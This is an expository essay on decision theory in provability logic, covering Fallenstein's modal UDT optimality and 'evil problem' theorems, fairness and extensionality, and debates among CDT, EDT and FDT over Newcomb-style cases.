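The rules for the box form a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. According to *A primer on provability logic*, you can use GL without memorising its rules by thinking about what PA proves. This works because GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence you get by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic.

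The argument below relies mainly on the facts that PA proves only truths and cannot prove its own consistency. The latter is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives for any consistent theory that meets a few conditions, including PA. The sentence ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, is therefore true but not provable in PA.

### Agents and environments as lists of formulas

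Fallenstein represents an agent as a list of formulas, one for each available act, such that GL proves that exactly one of the formulas is true. The agent takes the act whose formula is true. With two doors, the list has two formulas, A₁ for "the agent opens the left door" and A₂ for "the agent opens the right door". An agent that always opens the left door is the list (⊤, ⊥). Another agent, (¬□⊥, □⊥), opens the left door if PA is consistent and the right door otherwise. PA is consistent, so both agents open the left door.

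An environment is a similar list, U₁, U₂ and so on, with one formula for each outcome, ranked from best to worst. Only the ranking matters, so the amounts of money are just labels. A decision problem is an environment with slots for the agent's formulas. Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation, for example, reduces to two lines, where *a*₁ is one-boxing and *a*₂ is two-boxing:

P₁(*a*) = *a*₁ (the agent gets $1,000,000)

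P₂(*a*) = *a*₂ (the agent gets $1,000)

A decision procedure, T(*u*), is a list of formulas for the acts, with slots for the environment's formulas. These slots may appear only inside boxes. A procedure can therefore depend on whether PA proves "if I open the right door, I get $1,000", but not directly on whether that sentence is true. This formalizes the earlier rule that an agent may reason about the environment's text but not run it.

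### Why every pairing has one result

Putting a procedure into a problem creates a circle. The agent's choice depends on the environment, and the environment depends on the agent's choice. In symbols, the choice A has to satisfy

A ↔ T(P(A)).

No sentence *p* can satisfy the circular condition *p* ↔ ¬*p*, which is the situation of the two players who simulate each other when one copies and the other does the opposite. But a sentence can satisfy *p* ↔ ¬□*p*, which requires *p* to be true exactly when PA cannot prove it, because a sentence can be true without being provable. One such sentence is ¬□⊥.

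The fixed-point theorem generalises this example. If *p* appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes, there is a formula without *p* that satisfies the condition, and a computer program can find it. Any two solutions are provably equivalent, so there is effectively only one. The same holds for lists of formulas.

The condition A ↔ T(P(A)) always meets this requirement because T puts all its inputs inside boxes, so every A on the right is inside a box. Each procedure therefore makes exactly one choice in each problem and gets exactly one outcome.

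### Fairness as a formula

A problem is extensional if any two agents that make the same choice get the same outcome. Fallenstein calls it provably extensional if GL can prove this:

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*))

Here *a* ↔ *b* means that the two lists agree at every entry. Such a problem has an outcome map, *f*, whose entry *f*(*i*) is the outcome for the agent that always takes act *i*. Every other agent that takes act *i* gets the same outcome, whatever its reasons.

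A problem that uses the agent's formulas only outside boxes is always provably extensional, because its outcome depends only on which formula is true. Newcomb's problem as written above is an example.

The condition can fail when a slot appears inside a box. Suppose there is a prize if and only if PA proves that the agent opens the left door, so that P₁(*a*) = □*a*₁. The agent (⊤, ⊥) opens the left door and wins the prize. The agent (¬□⊥, □⊥) also opens the left door but gets no prize. PA cannot prove that this agent opens the left door, because that would mean proving its own consistency. A predictor that searches for proofs about the agents therefore treats them differently, even though a predictor that runs them would treat them alike.

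### Building the "evil" problem

In the proof, Fallenstein takes any procedure T in a setting with at least two acts and two outcomes and builds an "evil" problem for it in three steps.

1. **Write a comparison.** For two lists *a* and *b*, let F₁(*a*, *b*) = ¬(*a* ↔ *b*) and F₂(*a*, *b*) = (*a* ↔ *b*), and let the formula for any lower outcome be ⊥. The agent *a* gets the best outcome if it differs from *b* and the second best if it matches.
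2. **Find T's choice.** Use the fixed-point theorem to find a list B that satisfies B ↔ T(F(B, B)). This is what T chooses in an environment that compares T's choice with B.
3. **Open the problem to everyone.** Keep B in the second place and leave a slot in the first, so that P(*a*) = F(*a*, B).

This is a diagonal construction, which builds a problem by computing what a procedure would do in that same problem and penalising that choice. We still have to check that the problem is fair, that T does badly in it and that some other agent does better.

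The problem is provably extensional because *a* appears only outside boxes. B may contain boxes, but it is a fixed list that is the same for every agent.

T gets the second-best outcome. Its choice A in this problem must satisfy A ↔ T(P(A)). B satisfies the same condition, because P(B) is F(B, B). By the fixed-point theorem, this condition has only one solution, so A and B are provably equivalent, and T's choice matches B.

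Another agent gets the best outcome without reasoning about anything. Exactly one entry of B is true, so B stands for one particular act. An agent that always takes one of the other acts differs from B, so it gets the best outcome.

So no procedure of this kind gets the best available outcome in every fair problem. The proof does not depend on how T works, so it also applies to a cleverer T.

### An example with two doors

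Fallenstein's main example of a procedure is modal UDT, a version of Slepnev's UDT agent written in provability logic. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the acts in order. As soon as it finds that PA proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome", it takes that act. If it never finds such a proof, it takes the first act on the list.

Suppose the acts are opening the left door and opening the right door, in that order, and the outcomes are $1,000 and $0. In modal UDT's own evil problem, the $1,000 is behind whichever door modal UDT does not open.

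PA can prove that modal UDT's choice matches B, so it can prove that modal UDT gets $0. That makes the search peculiar. Given that proof, "if I open the left door, I get $1,000" amounts to "I do not open the left door". The search therefore comes down to this:

1. If PA proves that modal UDT does not open the left door, open the left door.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that modal UDT does not open the right door, open the right door.
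3. Otherwise, open the left door, because PA proves that this yields $0.

Neither of the proofs in steps 1 and 2 can exist. If one did, modal UDT would do what PA had proved it would not do, but PA proves only truths. So modal UDT reaches step 3, opens the left door and gets nothing, while an agent that always opens the right door gets $1,000.

We know this because we know that PA proves only truths. PA cannot use that premise about itself, so it has to allow for three cases:

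| Peano arithmetic is… | Modal UDT opens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| inconsistent | Left | PA proves everything, so step 1 applies |
| consistent, but proves that it is inconsistent | Right | PA proves that the top row applies, and so that modal UDT opens the left door, so step 2 applies |
| consistent, and does not prove that it is inconsistent | Left | PA proves neither sentence, so step 3 applies |

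The bottom row is true. PA cannot rule out the middle row, although it looks absurd because it describes a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. In symbols, B₂ is ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, and B₁ is its negation. B₁ is true but PA cannot prove it, so PA cannot prove which door has the money.

### An axiom that is enough for one problem

Modal UDT loses here because it lacks a single fact, which could be added as an axiom. Fallenstein's positive theorem is that this fix works for every provably extensional problem. There is always a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome any agent can get. The change is easy to write in provability logic. PA with φ added proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA alone proves φ → ψ, so the strengthened version uses □(φ → ψ) wherever modal UDT used □ψ.

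The proof takes φ to be the outcome map. For each act *i*, φ has a clause stating that the agent that always takes *i* gets *f*(*i*). Every clause is true by the definition of the map.

Let *j*\* be the best outcome in the map, and let *i*\* be the first act on the list that yields it. The strengthened system can prove "if I take *i*\*, I get *j*\*" because φ includes what the agent that always takes *i*\* gets, and the problem is provably extensional, so anyone who takes *i*\* gets the same outcome.

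The remaining danger is that the search stops too early, on a misleading proof like the ones that Slepnev's agent had to guard against. Suppose, then, that the search stops at an earlier pair, an outcome *j*′ and an act *i*′. The agent takes *i*′. The system proves only truths, since PA does and φ is true, so the agent really does get *j*′. There are two possibilities:

- If *j*′ is better than *j*\*, the agent has done better than the best entry in the outcome map, which is impossible.
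- If *j*′ is equal to *j*\*, then *i*′ comes earlier on the list than *i*\* and yields the same outcome. But *i*\* was the first act to do so.

So the search reaches *i*\*, and the agent takes it. The agent never acts on a misleading proof, because doing so would make the proven sentence false.

In the two-door example, φ amounts to "plain modal UDT opens the left door". The strengthened agent proves that the right door yields $1,000, then opens that door.

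In the version of the theorem just described, φ is a complete list of which act leads to what, so to some extent the agent is given the answer. The result is still not trivial, because a proof-searching agent that knows the payoffs can go wrong by believing something false about an act it is not going to take, and the proof rules that out.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* answers the objection better, with an observation that it credits to Fallenstein and a collaborator named Marcello. The extra axiom need not mention the problem. The sentences in the series ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on are all true, and each is stronger than the last. If we assume a sentence far enough along the series, any given formula of provability logic without variables becomes provable or refutable. The entries in an outcome map are formulas of this kind, so a strong enough sentence in the series settles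 the whole map.

The two-door example needs the second sentence. Adding ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, rules out only the top row of the table, and the agent still cannot tell whether modal UDT opens the left or the right door. Adding ¬□□⊥, the statement that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, also rules out the middle row, because PA does prove its own inconsistency in that row. The system can then prove that plain modal UDT opens the left door, and the strengthened agent opens the right one without needing any added assumption about the doors.

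Like Slepnev's original agent, modal UDT needs a halting oracle to determine when no proof exists. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a more complicated version of the result for agents that search only for proofs up to a limited length.

### Doing at least as well as any rival

A commenter on the positive theorem suggested comparing modal UDT with a particular rival instead of with the best possible result. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves this stronger version. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any given rival procedure if modal UDT's proof system contains only truths and can prove both what the rival chooses and what the rival gets.

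Suppose the rival takes act *r* and gets outcome *s*. The system can prove both facts. By extensionality, it can also prove "if I take *r*, I get *s*". Modal UDT searches from the best outcome down, so it either stops at this sentence and gets *s*, or stops earlier with an outcome that is at least as good. Since the system proves only truths, modal UDT gets the outcome named in the sentence where it stops.

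The original theorem follows from this one when the rival is an agent that always takes the best act and the extra axiom is strong enough to prove what that agent gets. The stronger version also applies when nobody knows which act is best. Modal UDT still does at least as well as a mediocre rival whose result is known, because it can copy the rival's act if it finds nothing better.

### Predictors that search for proofs

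Both positive theorems require the problem to be provably extensional. Without this condition, there are pairs of very simple problems such that every procedure loses at least one of the two. In one such pair, the agent wins a prize in the first problem if and only if PA proves that it opens the left door, and in the second if and only if PA proves that it opens the right door. An agent that always opens the left door wins the first, and one that always opens the right door wins the second, but no procedure wins both.

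To see why, suppose that PA is inconsistent. It then proves everything, so every sentence that begins with a box is true. A procedure's choice depends on its environment only through such sentences, so it opens the same door in both problems. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, the procedure opens the same door in both problems".

The procedure can win both prizes only if PA proves that the procedure opens the left door in one problem and the right door in the other. PA would then prove that the doors differ, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency.

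This loss differs from the one in the evil problem because both environments are fixed and neither environment's definition mentions a procedure. Each is easy to win on its own, unlike Death in Damascus, where a single environment is enough to make every agent lose. A stronger proof system for the agent would not help, because the prizes depend on what PA can prove about the agent, not on what the agent can prove. The example shows that the positive theorems depend heavily on predictors that respond only to the agent's choice.

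### How both theorems can be true

The negative theorem is that every procedure fails in some fair problem. The positive theorem is that modal UDT can get the best outcome in any fair problem. The two are consistent because "modal UDT" covers many procedures, one for each extra axiom.

In the negative theorem, we choose the procedure and then build an evil problem for it, whereas in the positive theorem, we choose the problem first and then find an axiom for it. The axiom produces a new procedure, for which we can build another evil problem.

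Plain modal UDT opens the left door in its own evil problem, while the agent strengthened with φ opens the right door there and wins. But in the evil problem built for the strengthened agent, that agent opens the left door and gets nothing. The argument about the three steps still applies, with PA plus φ in place of PA.

The two evil problems therefore have the same outcome map:

| | Plain modal UDT's evil problem | The strengthened agent's evil problem |
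|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | $0 | $0 |
| Open the right door | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Yet the strengthened agent wins in the problem aimed at plain modal UDT, where it can prove what the outcome map is, and loses in the problem aimed at itself, where it can't. Fallenstein therefore notes that the outcome map is not all that matters about a problem. Two problems can reward exactly the same acts, and a procedure can still find the rewarded act in only one of them, because the rules that produce the map are harder for it to work out in the other.

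The sequence continues even if we add all the consistency axioms at once, instead of just enough for one problem. The resulting agent makes the best choice in every provably extensional problem written with the original box, but it searches for proofs in a stronger system than PA. With a box for that system, the three steps of the construction produce an evil problem for this agent too.

### Does the loser lack only a computation?

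A commenter on the negative theorem argued that it depends on a computational trick, in which the winning agent knows more but isn't wiser. Suppose a CDT agent beats a UDT agent in the UDT agent's evil problem. To choose a door, the CDT agent has to work out which one the UDT agent opens and then open a different one. This takes more thinking, so we should expect it to do better, just as we'd expect an agent with eleven years to think to do better than one with ten. If someone told the UDT agent what the CDT agent had decided, the UDT agent could make the same choice and do equally well.

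The stronger positive theorem makes much of this precise. If the environment stays the same and modal UDT is given a proof system that can prove what a rival does and gets, modal UDT will do at least as well as the rival. In the two-door example, the only missing information is the sentence ¬□□⊥. The loss is therefore hardly evidence against modal UDT's principle of taking the act with the best provable outcome, since the same principle wins once that true sentence is added as an axiom.

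But the argument needs two corrections. First, the winner does not have to think for longer, or at all, since an agent that always opens the right-hand door gets the $1,000 by luck. Second, a rival's decision is informative only if the rival chose by working out where the money was, as the commenter's CDT agent does. Telling modal UDT what the lucky agent decides would be useless, because modal UDT could easily have proved that already and still cannot prove that the money is behind the right-hand door. The theorem therefore requires a proof of what the rival gets as well as what it chooses.

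More importantly, no version of modal UDT whose proof system contains only truths can prove that some rival gets the best outcome on that version's own evil problem. If it could, then by the stronger positive theorem it would get the best outcome too, which contradicts the negative theorem. This holds whichever true axioms we give it. We can add the missing fact as an axiom only if the environment goes on simulating the version without it, in which case the problem no longer targets the agent that has the axiom.

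The commenter also thought the difficulty would disappear if agents could choose at random and the environment could not observe the result. With two doors, randomising gives the target an even chance. Fallenstein replied with drnickbone's ten-box problem, where the target wins at most 10% of the time even if it randomises, while another agent can win every time. The commenter answered that this was a computational trick too, because the target could do as well as the other agent if someone told it that agent's decision.

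A follow-up comment describes a case in which even that information does not help. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 equals the probability that a UDT agent would take one box *after being told that the CDT agent takes both*. The simulated agent now has the same information as the player. Suppose UDT agents take one box with probability *p* in this situation. The opaque box is then full with probability *p*, and on average a UDT player gets

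*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000.

This is highest when *p* is 1. The UDT player then gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000, as in drnickbone's Problem 1. If UDT agents copied the CDT agent's decision, the opaque box would be empty.

The case also settles the commenter's doubt about sudden jumps, because the target is at a disadvantage even without them. In the ten-box problem, a tiny change in the target's probabilities can move the money to a different box. Here the chance of a full box rises smoothly with *p*, and the target still ends up $1,000 behind.

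## Two ways to measure what an agent lost

In an evil problem, the target gets the second-best outcome and some other agent gets the best. Whether the target lost anything by its choice depends on what we compare its result with. We could compare it with what a different agent would have gotten in the target's place, or with what the target would have gotten if it had chosen differently.

### Replacing the agent or changing its choice

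Fallenstein separates two comparisons in *Third-person counterfactuals*. In the replacement comparison, we put other agents into the same environment and see whether any does better. In the changed-choice comparison, we work out what the same agent would have got by choosing differently. The theorems about evil problems and modal UDT use the replacement comparison. Fallenstein, Easwaran and Soares considered both before proving the positive theorem and chose replacement because it looked easier to analyse. But Fallenstein thinks the changed-choice comparison is probably the one we really care about.

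The two-door problem aimed at X shows how the two measures differ. If X is the player, the program runs X twice, first to place the money and then to open a door. Replacing the player changes only the second run, so the money stays where it is, while changing X's choice changes both runs, so the money moves to the other door.

| Agent and problem | Result | Best result of any other agent | Result if it had chosen differently |
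|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that stays, Death in Damascus | $0 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| An agent that flees, Death in Damascus | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A TDT agent that takes both boxes, Discrimination | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| X, the two-door problem aimed at X | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

In Death in Damascus, the comparisons agree. Fleeing wastes $1,000 on either one, and neither brings survival within reach.

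The replacement comparison and the changed-choice comparison give different results in both Discrimination and X's problem, for opposite reasons. In Discrimination, a replacement gets more because the predictor no longer detects TDT, which changing only the agent's choice would not achieve. In X's problem, a replacement gets more because the environment still runs X, whereas if X chose differently, that run would change too. We can dismiss the TDT agent's loss because Discrimination is unfair. X's problem is extensional, so we can't dismiss X's loss as unfair, and it counts against X on the replacement comparison but not on the changed-choice comparison.

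Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives an example with no predictor. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, your father would probably have had none, so FDT tells you to have them. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and a happier life, so FDT loses on the replacement comparison. But if FDT had recommended against having children, its follower would probably never have been born.

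The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He finds it unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares are judging acts, agents or decision procedures when they say that FDT gets the most utility. The distinction matters in a case called Bomb. You can take the left box for free or pay $100 to take the right one. A predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put a bomb in the left box if and only if she expected you to take the right one. She also wrote you a note saying that the bomb is there.

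FDT recommends the left box. Among agents who would take it even after reading such a note, only one in a trillion trillion finds a bomb, and the others save $100. But anyone who finds the bomb and takes the left box burns to death. MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain of what each act will bring should choose the better one. So a procedure that does well on average can still recommend a terrible act in a particular case.

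### Giving each agent its own version of the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a third measure, which compares how Fiona, their FDT agent, does in the problem "act differently from Fiona" with how Carl, their CDT agent, does in "act differently from Carl".

With two doors and $1,000, every procedure gets nothing in the game that names it, so they all tie on this measure. This is because an environment that always names whoever is playing has the same effect as one that runs the player, which is the two-door problem that every agent loses.

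The same change turns drnickbone's Problem 1 into Newcomb's problem, where TDT agents end up much richer than CDT agents. But a causal theorist who already thinks Newcomb's problem is an unfair test has no reason to accept this test.

Finding the matching problem is easy here because the program contains a name we can change. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for finding a match, and they leave open whether one always exists.

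Suppose program A always opens the left door and program B always opens the right. The environment "differ from A" puts $1,000 behind the right door, but an environment could also put it there without referring to any program. If we treat the problem as aimed at A, we compare A's result with B's result in the matching problem, "differ from B", where the money is behind the left door. Each program gets nothing, so they tie. If we treat it as an ordinary problem, we compare both programs on that same problem, and B does better. The outcome map is the same under both descriptions, so we can't use it to choose between them.

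### Skalse's argument, premise by premise

The target of Skalse's two-box recipe also loses only on the replacement comparison. To treat this as a fault in the target theory, XDT, we need four premises:

1. The problem aimed at XDT is fair.
2. XDT permits at least one act in it.
3. Followers of XDT and followers of a rival theory face the same problem.
4. If the rival's followers do better in the same problem, XDT's followers chose wrongly.

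Skalse finds no obvious principle for calling the problem unfair. An agent can win it, and the player's theory does not affect what the boxes contain.

Someone could instead deny that a theory must always permit an act. Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism, for example, permits only ratifiable choices, and some problems have none. Skalse does not count such a theory as satisfactory. Its followers could not be accused of choosing wrongly, but only because it had given them no advice. Andy Egan's refinement, lexical ratificationism, always permits something, so the recipe works against it.

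A more promising response is to deny that the agents face the same problem. In the version aimed at EDT, for example, only the EDT agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the opaque box contains. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two agents' situations can be equivalent:

- They are physically equivalent if the possible states, the acts, their consequences and the value of each outcome are the same.
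- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Followers of XDT and followers of its rival are in situations that are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent. If agents must be in situations equivalent in all three ways to face the same problem, nobody has beaten XDT at it.

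Skalse points out a drawback to this. Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent face Newcomb's problem and each knows its own theory. The EDT agent can predict that it will take one box and infer that the opaque box contains the million, while the CDT agent can predict that it will take both and infer that the opaque box is empty. They are in different epistemic states, so the one-boxer's extra $999,000 no longer shows that one theory beat the other at the same problem. It could still show this if neither agent could predict its own choice.

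The same standard would excuse the $1,000 wasted in Death in Damascus. An agent that knows it will stay expects Death to be in Damascus, while one that knows it will flee expects Death to be in Aleppo. It is strange that agents become harder to compare as they learn more about themselves. Anyone who uses this excuse for an FDT agent's loss in a problem designed to punish FDT must also give up some of the main evidence against CDT.

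The remaining response is that XDT's followers chose rightly even though others did better, just as buying a lottery ticket can be irrational even if the ticket wins. But Skalse notes that the comparison is imperfect, because a player in the two-box problem has information that logically determines what is in the opaque box.

A better defence relies on the changed-choice comparison. XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a follower of the rival theory gets $2,000 by taking the opaque box, and it would be odd to call that choice wrong. The right act would then depend on which theory the agent follows. Skalse does not see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems after all.

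### Rachel's excuse and Fiona's

If an FDT agent may excuse its loss in this way, perhaps a CDT agent may excuse its loss in Newcomb's problem. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, offers that excuse through two characters, Rachel and Irene. A psychologist puts $1,000,000 in the account of anyone she expects to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refuses the offer and gets the $1,000,000, while Rachel accepts and gets only the $1,000.

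Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. Rachel answers that the psychologist knew which type of person she was, so $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse the money. Rachel admits she does, but denies that this makes taking it a mistake. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies Irene nothing except a choice, which Rachel could make herself. The advice is: "Just do the act you envy."

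This advice causes trouble for Fiona as well. The environment that names her pays anyone who opens the other door, no matter how they decide to open it. When Carl opens it and gets $1,000, Fiona can envy only his choice, since she would have been paid for opening it too. If Rachel should just refuse the $1,000, it seems Fiona should just open the other door.

Fiona's defender can answer that if Fiona had opened the other door, her copy would have done the same, and the money would have been elsewhere. Rachel can similarly answer that if she had refused the $1,000, her account would still have been empty. Each is right that a different choice would have left the agent no richer, if we hold fixed that Fiona's copy chooses as she does and that Rachel's account is empty.

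One might try to separate them by asking what they would choose in advance. Causal theorists agree that you should bind yourself to one-boxing before the prediction if you can. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would therefore become a different kind of agent. So by her own theory, Rachel would have wanted to change beforehand.

Fiona would sometimes want to be a different agent too. If someone offered before the game to make her open the other door, and made no such offer to her copy, she would gain $1,000 by accepting. Rachel would gain from changing because the psychologist's prediction would change with her, while Fiona would gain because her copy would stay the same. So wanting to be a different agent doesn't distinguish Rachel's loss from Fiona's.

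### What stays fixed when the choice changes

The excuses depend on what "if she had chosen differently" means. Lewis says one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire".

Suppose you can see that the million-dollar box is empty. Schwarz argues that in ordinary English, it is natural to say that if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. If the predictor is very reliable, he also allows a "backtracking" reading, on which a different choice would have meant a different past, and you would have got the million. But the ordinary reading is still available, and it becomes more natural as the predictor becomes less reliable. How much money each kind of agent ends up with is not evidence about what an English sentence means.

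Each decision theory has its own way of supposing that an agent had chosen differently. The table applies all three methods to agents that followed their own theories and faced perfect predictors. In the termite example, the house has no termites and the EDT agent has paid the $1,000.

| Agent and result | Hold fixed what the act can't cause (CDT) | Treat the act as evidence (EDT) | Change the procedure's output everywhere (FDT) |
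|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, Newcomb's problem: $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT agent, termite letter: −$1,000 | $0 | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| FDT agent, two-door problem aimed at FDT: $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Each theory recommends whichever act looks best by its own standard, so none of these agents could have done better by the standard of its own theory. Each could have done better by at least one other standard. The changed-choice column in the earlier table used FDT's way of supposing a different choice. A causal theorist would fill in X's entry with $1,000 and conclude that X's choice was a mistake.

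An agent can still fail by its own theory's standard, as a CDT agent does in Death in Damascus, where it regrets whichever city it chooses. In general, a choice meets that standard only if it is ratifiable.

Defining a fair problem as one whose outcome depends only on what the agent does in it won't settle the dispute, because "depends" can be read in the same three ways. Schwarz expects evidential theorists to mean evidential dependence. Causal theorists will say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz accepts that, on one special reading, FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he considers that reading "tailored to FDT".

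Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that difficulties with the idea of control cannot decide between FDT and CDT. If an FDT agent cannot control a mathematical function because the function has only one output for a given input, then a deterministic CDT agent cannot control its act either, because it can physically take only one.

The parties also disagree about what counts as having the same opportunities. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a debate in which a two-boxer, Chloe, objects that one-boxers compare the riches of people who had different opportunities. When her opponent asks which comparison would be fair, she resorts to familiar formulations of CDT. Wells presents a problem in which EDT agents supposedly end up poorer than CDT agents with the same opportunities. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed answers that Wells's central example could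 describe any of four decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them.

Another difficulty for FDT's reading is that it requires a fact about which physical processes run the same procedure. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever ours would not, and no minus sign whenever ours would. The calculators do the same calculation if the sign means "positive" abroad, but different ones if it means "negative" in both countries. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines whether they do the same calculation. Fiona's excuse depends on this kind of fact, because it works only if her copy's choice would have changed with hers.

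The post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* criticises the idea of supposing that a known program had a different output. If you learn that you are a robot and run your source code after acting, you will find that it outputs the action you took. It is hard to say what the world would be like if that code had output something else.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that what you expect if you were to do something should equal what you expect given that you do it. It argues that anyone for whom these differ will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But this standard is close to EDT's. If we adopted it as the test, the EDT agent who paid $1,000 over the termites would have made no mistake, and a causal theorist would say that we had assumed the answer.

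### The altered 5-and-10 problem

Fallenstein tried to make the changed-choice comparison exact with proofs. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, an act leads to an outcome if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if the agent takes this act, it gets this outcome" and does not prove that the agent won't take the act. The second condition excludes misleading proofs about acts that PA has ruled out.

This test sometimes gives no answer. If an agent's program is just "open the left door", PA proves that the agent doesn't open the right one, so the test cannot determine what would have happened if it had. The test also gives no answer if PA cannot prove which outcome an act would bring. Fallenstein calls a case fully informative when every act leads to some outcome.

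By this test, modal UDT always does as well as possible in fully informative cases, because its search stops at the best outcome that any act leads to. Modal UDT's own evil problem is one such case. PA proves that modal UDT gets $0 whichever door it opens, and cannot rule out its opening either one. So modal UDT would have gained nothing by choosing differently, which seems right.

The same test gives an answer that seems wrong in a variation on the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10. *UDT with Known Search Order* describes how an agent that acts on proofs can end up taking the $5. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves the misleading sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", because it proves that the agent does not take the $10. If the agent finds that proof, it takes the $5. PA can therefore prove "if PA proves that the agent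 takes the $5, then it does". By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves that a sentence is true if provable, PA proves the sentence itself. So PA proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does.

Modal UDT avoids this trap because it first searches for proofs about the best outcome. If PA proved that modal UDT would not take the $10, PA would also prove "if modal UDT takes the $10, it gets $10", and modal UDT would find that proof and take the $10.

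Fallenstein's altered problem adds a rule. An agent that takes the $5 gets $5. An agent that takes the $10 gets $10, unless PA proves that it does not take the $10, in which case it gets nothing. With *a*₁ for taking the $10 and *a*₂ for taking the $5, and with dollar amounts as labels for Fallenstein's three ranked outcomes, the problem is:

P₁(*a*) = *a*₁ ∧ ¬□¬*a*₁ (the agent gets $10)

P₂(*a*) = *a*₂ (the agent gets $5)

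P₃(*a*) = *a*₁ ∧ □¬*a*₁ (the agent gets $0)

The penalty never applies, because PA proves only truths. If PA proves that an agent does not take the $10, the agent doesn't take it, so any agent that takes the $10 gets $10. Modal UDT nevertheless takes the $5. To see why, let S be the sentence "if modal UDT takes the $10, then PA proves that it does not".

1. PA proves "if modal UDT takes the $5, it gets $5", so the search stops there at the latest. Modal UDT therefore takes the $10 only if it has already found a proof that doing so yields $10 or a proof that it yields $5.
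2. Suppose PA proves S. By the added rule, PA then also proves that taking the $10 yields $0.
3. If modal UDT still takes the $10, PA has proved that this yields $0 and also that it yields some other amount. PA therefore proves that modal UDT does not take the $10, which makes S true.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

S is therefore true. If modal UDT took the $10, PA would have proved that it did not, which is impossible because PA proves only truths. So modal UDT takes the $5.

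Taking the $5 passes the proof-based test. PA proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0, and it does not rule out either act. The case is therefore fully informative, and the $5 has the higher provable payoff. But an agent that always takes the $10 gets $10 in the same environment.

The test goes wrong because it covers every situation that PA cannot rule out. Among these, modal UDT takes the $10 only in situations where PA supposedly proves that it does not, and under the rule it then gets nothing. None of those is the actual situation. Fallenstein finds this more worrying than a case where the test gives no answer, because here we get no warning that the answer is unreliable.

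The positive theorem about modal UDT does not cover this problem. Fallenstein thought the problem was probably not provably extensional, and two simple agents confirm this. One always takes the $10, and the other takes it only if PA is consistent. Both get $10, but PA cannot prove that if both agents take the $10, they get the same payoff.

Even so, modal UDT gets the $10 here if we add one axiom, that PA is consistent. PA can prove that if PA were inconsistent, this strengthened agent would take the $10, because it would find a proof of anything it looked for, and it looks first for a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $10". So if PA also proved that the agent did not take the $10, PA would prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do. Since the agent assumes that PA is consistent, it can conclude that PA has no such proof and that taking the $10 will get it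 $10, so it takes the $10. But if we rewrite the rule to refer to proofs in the strengthened system instead of PA, the strengthened agent takes the $5 for the same reason as before.

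## Mixed cases and how likely the environment is

An environment can name two theories in exactly the same way and still leave the followers of one poorer. In the coin-toss version of drnickbone's Problem 1, where the predictor simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, TDT agents average $500,000 and CDT agents $501,000. (A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives $500,500 for CDT agents, which leaves out the $1,000 that a CDT agent gets when the opaque box is empty.)

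Because the coin is fair, swapping the two names would change nothing. This is awkward for the comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, in which each theory faces the version of the problem that names it. When the program names one theory at a time, TDT agents win that comparison by $1,000,000 to $1,000. When it names both, the two versions are the same problem, and CDT agents win by $1,000. EDT agents, whom the program does not name, also get $501,000.

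Another commenter replies that CDT makes "a stupid mistake" here and merely pays less for it than TDT does. CDT agents earn more only because they benefit from TDT's one-boxing and also keep the $1,000 in the transparent box. TDT could match them only by also recommending that agents take both boxes, which would leave everyone with $1,000.

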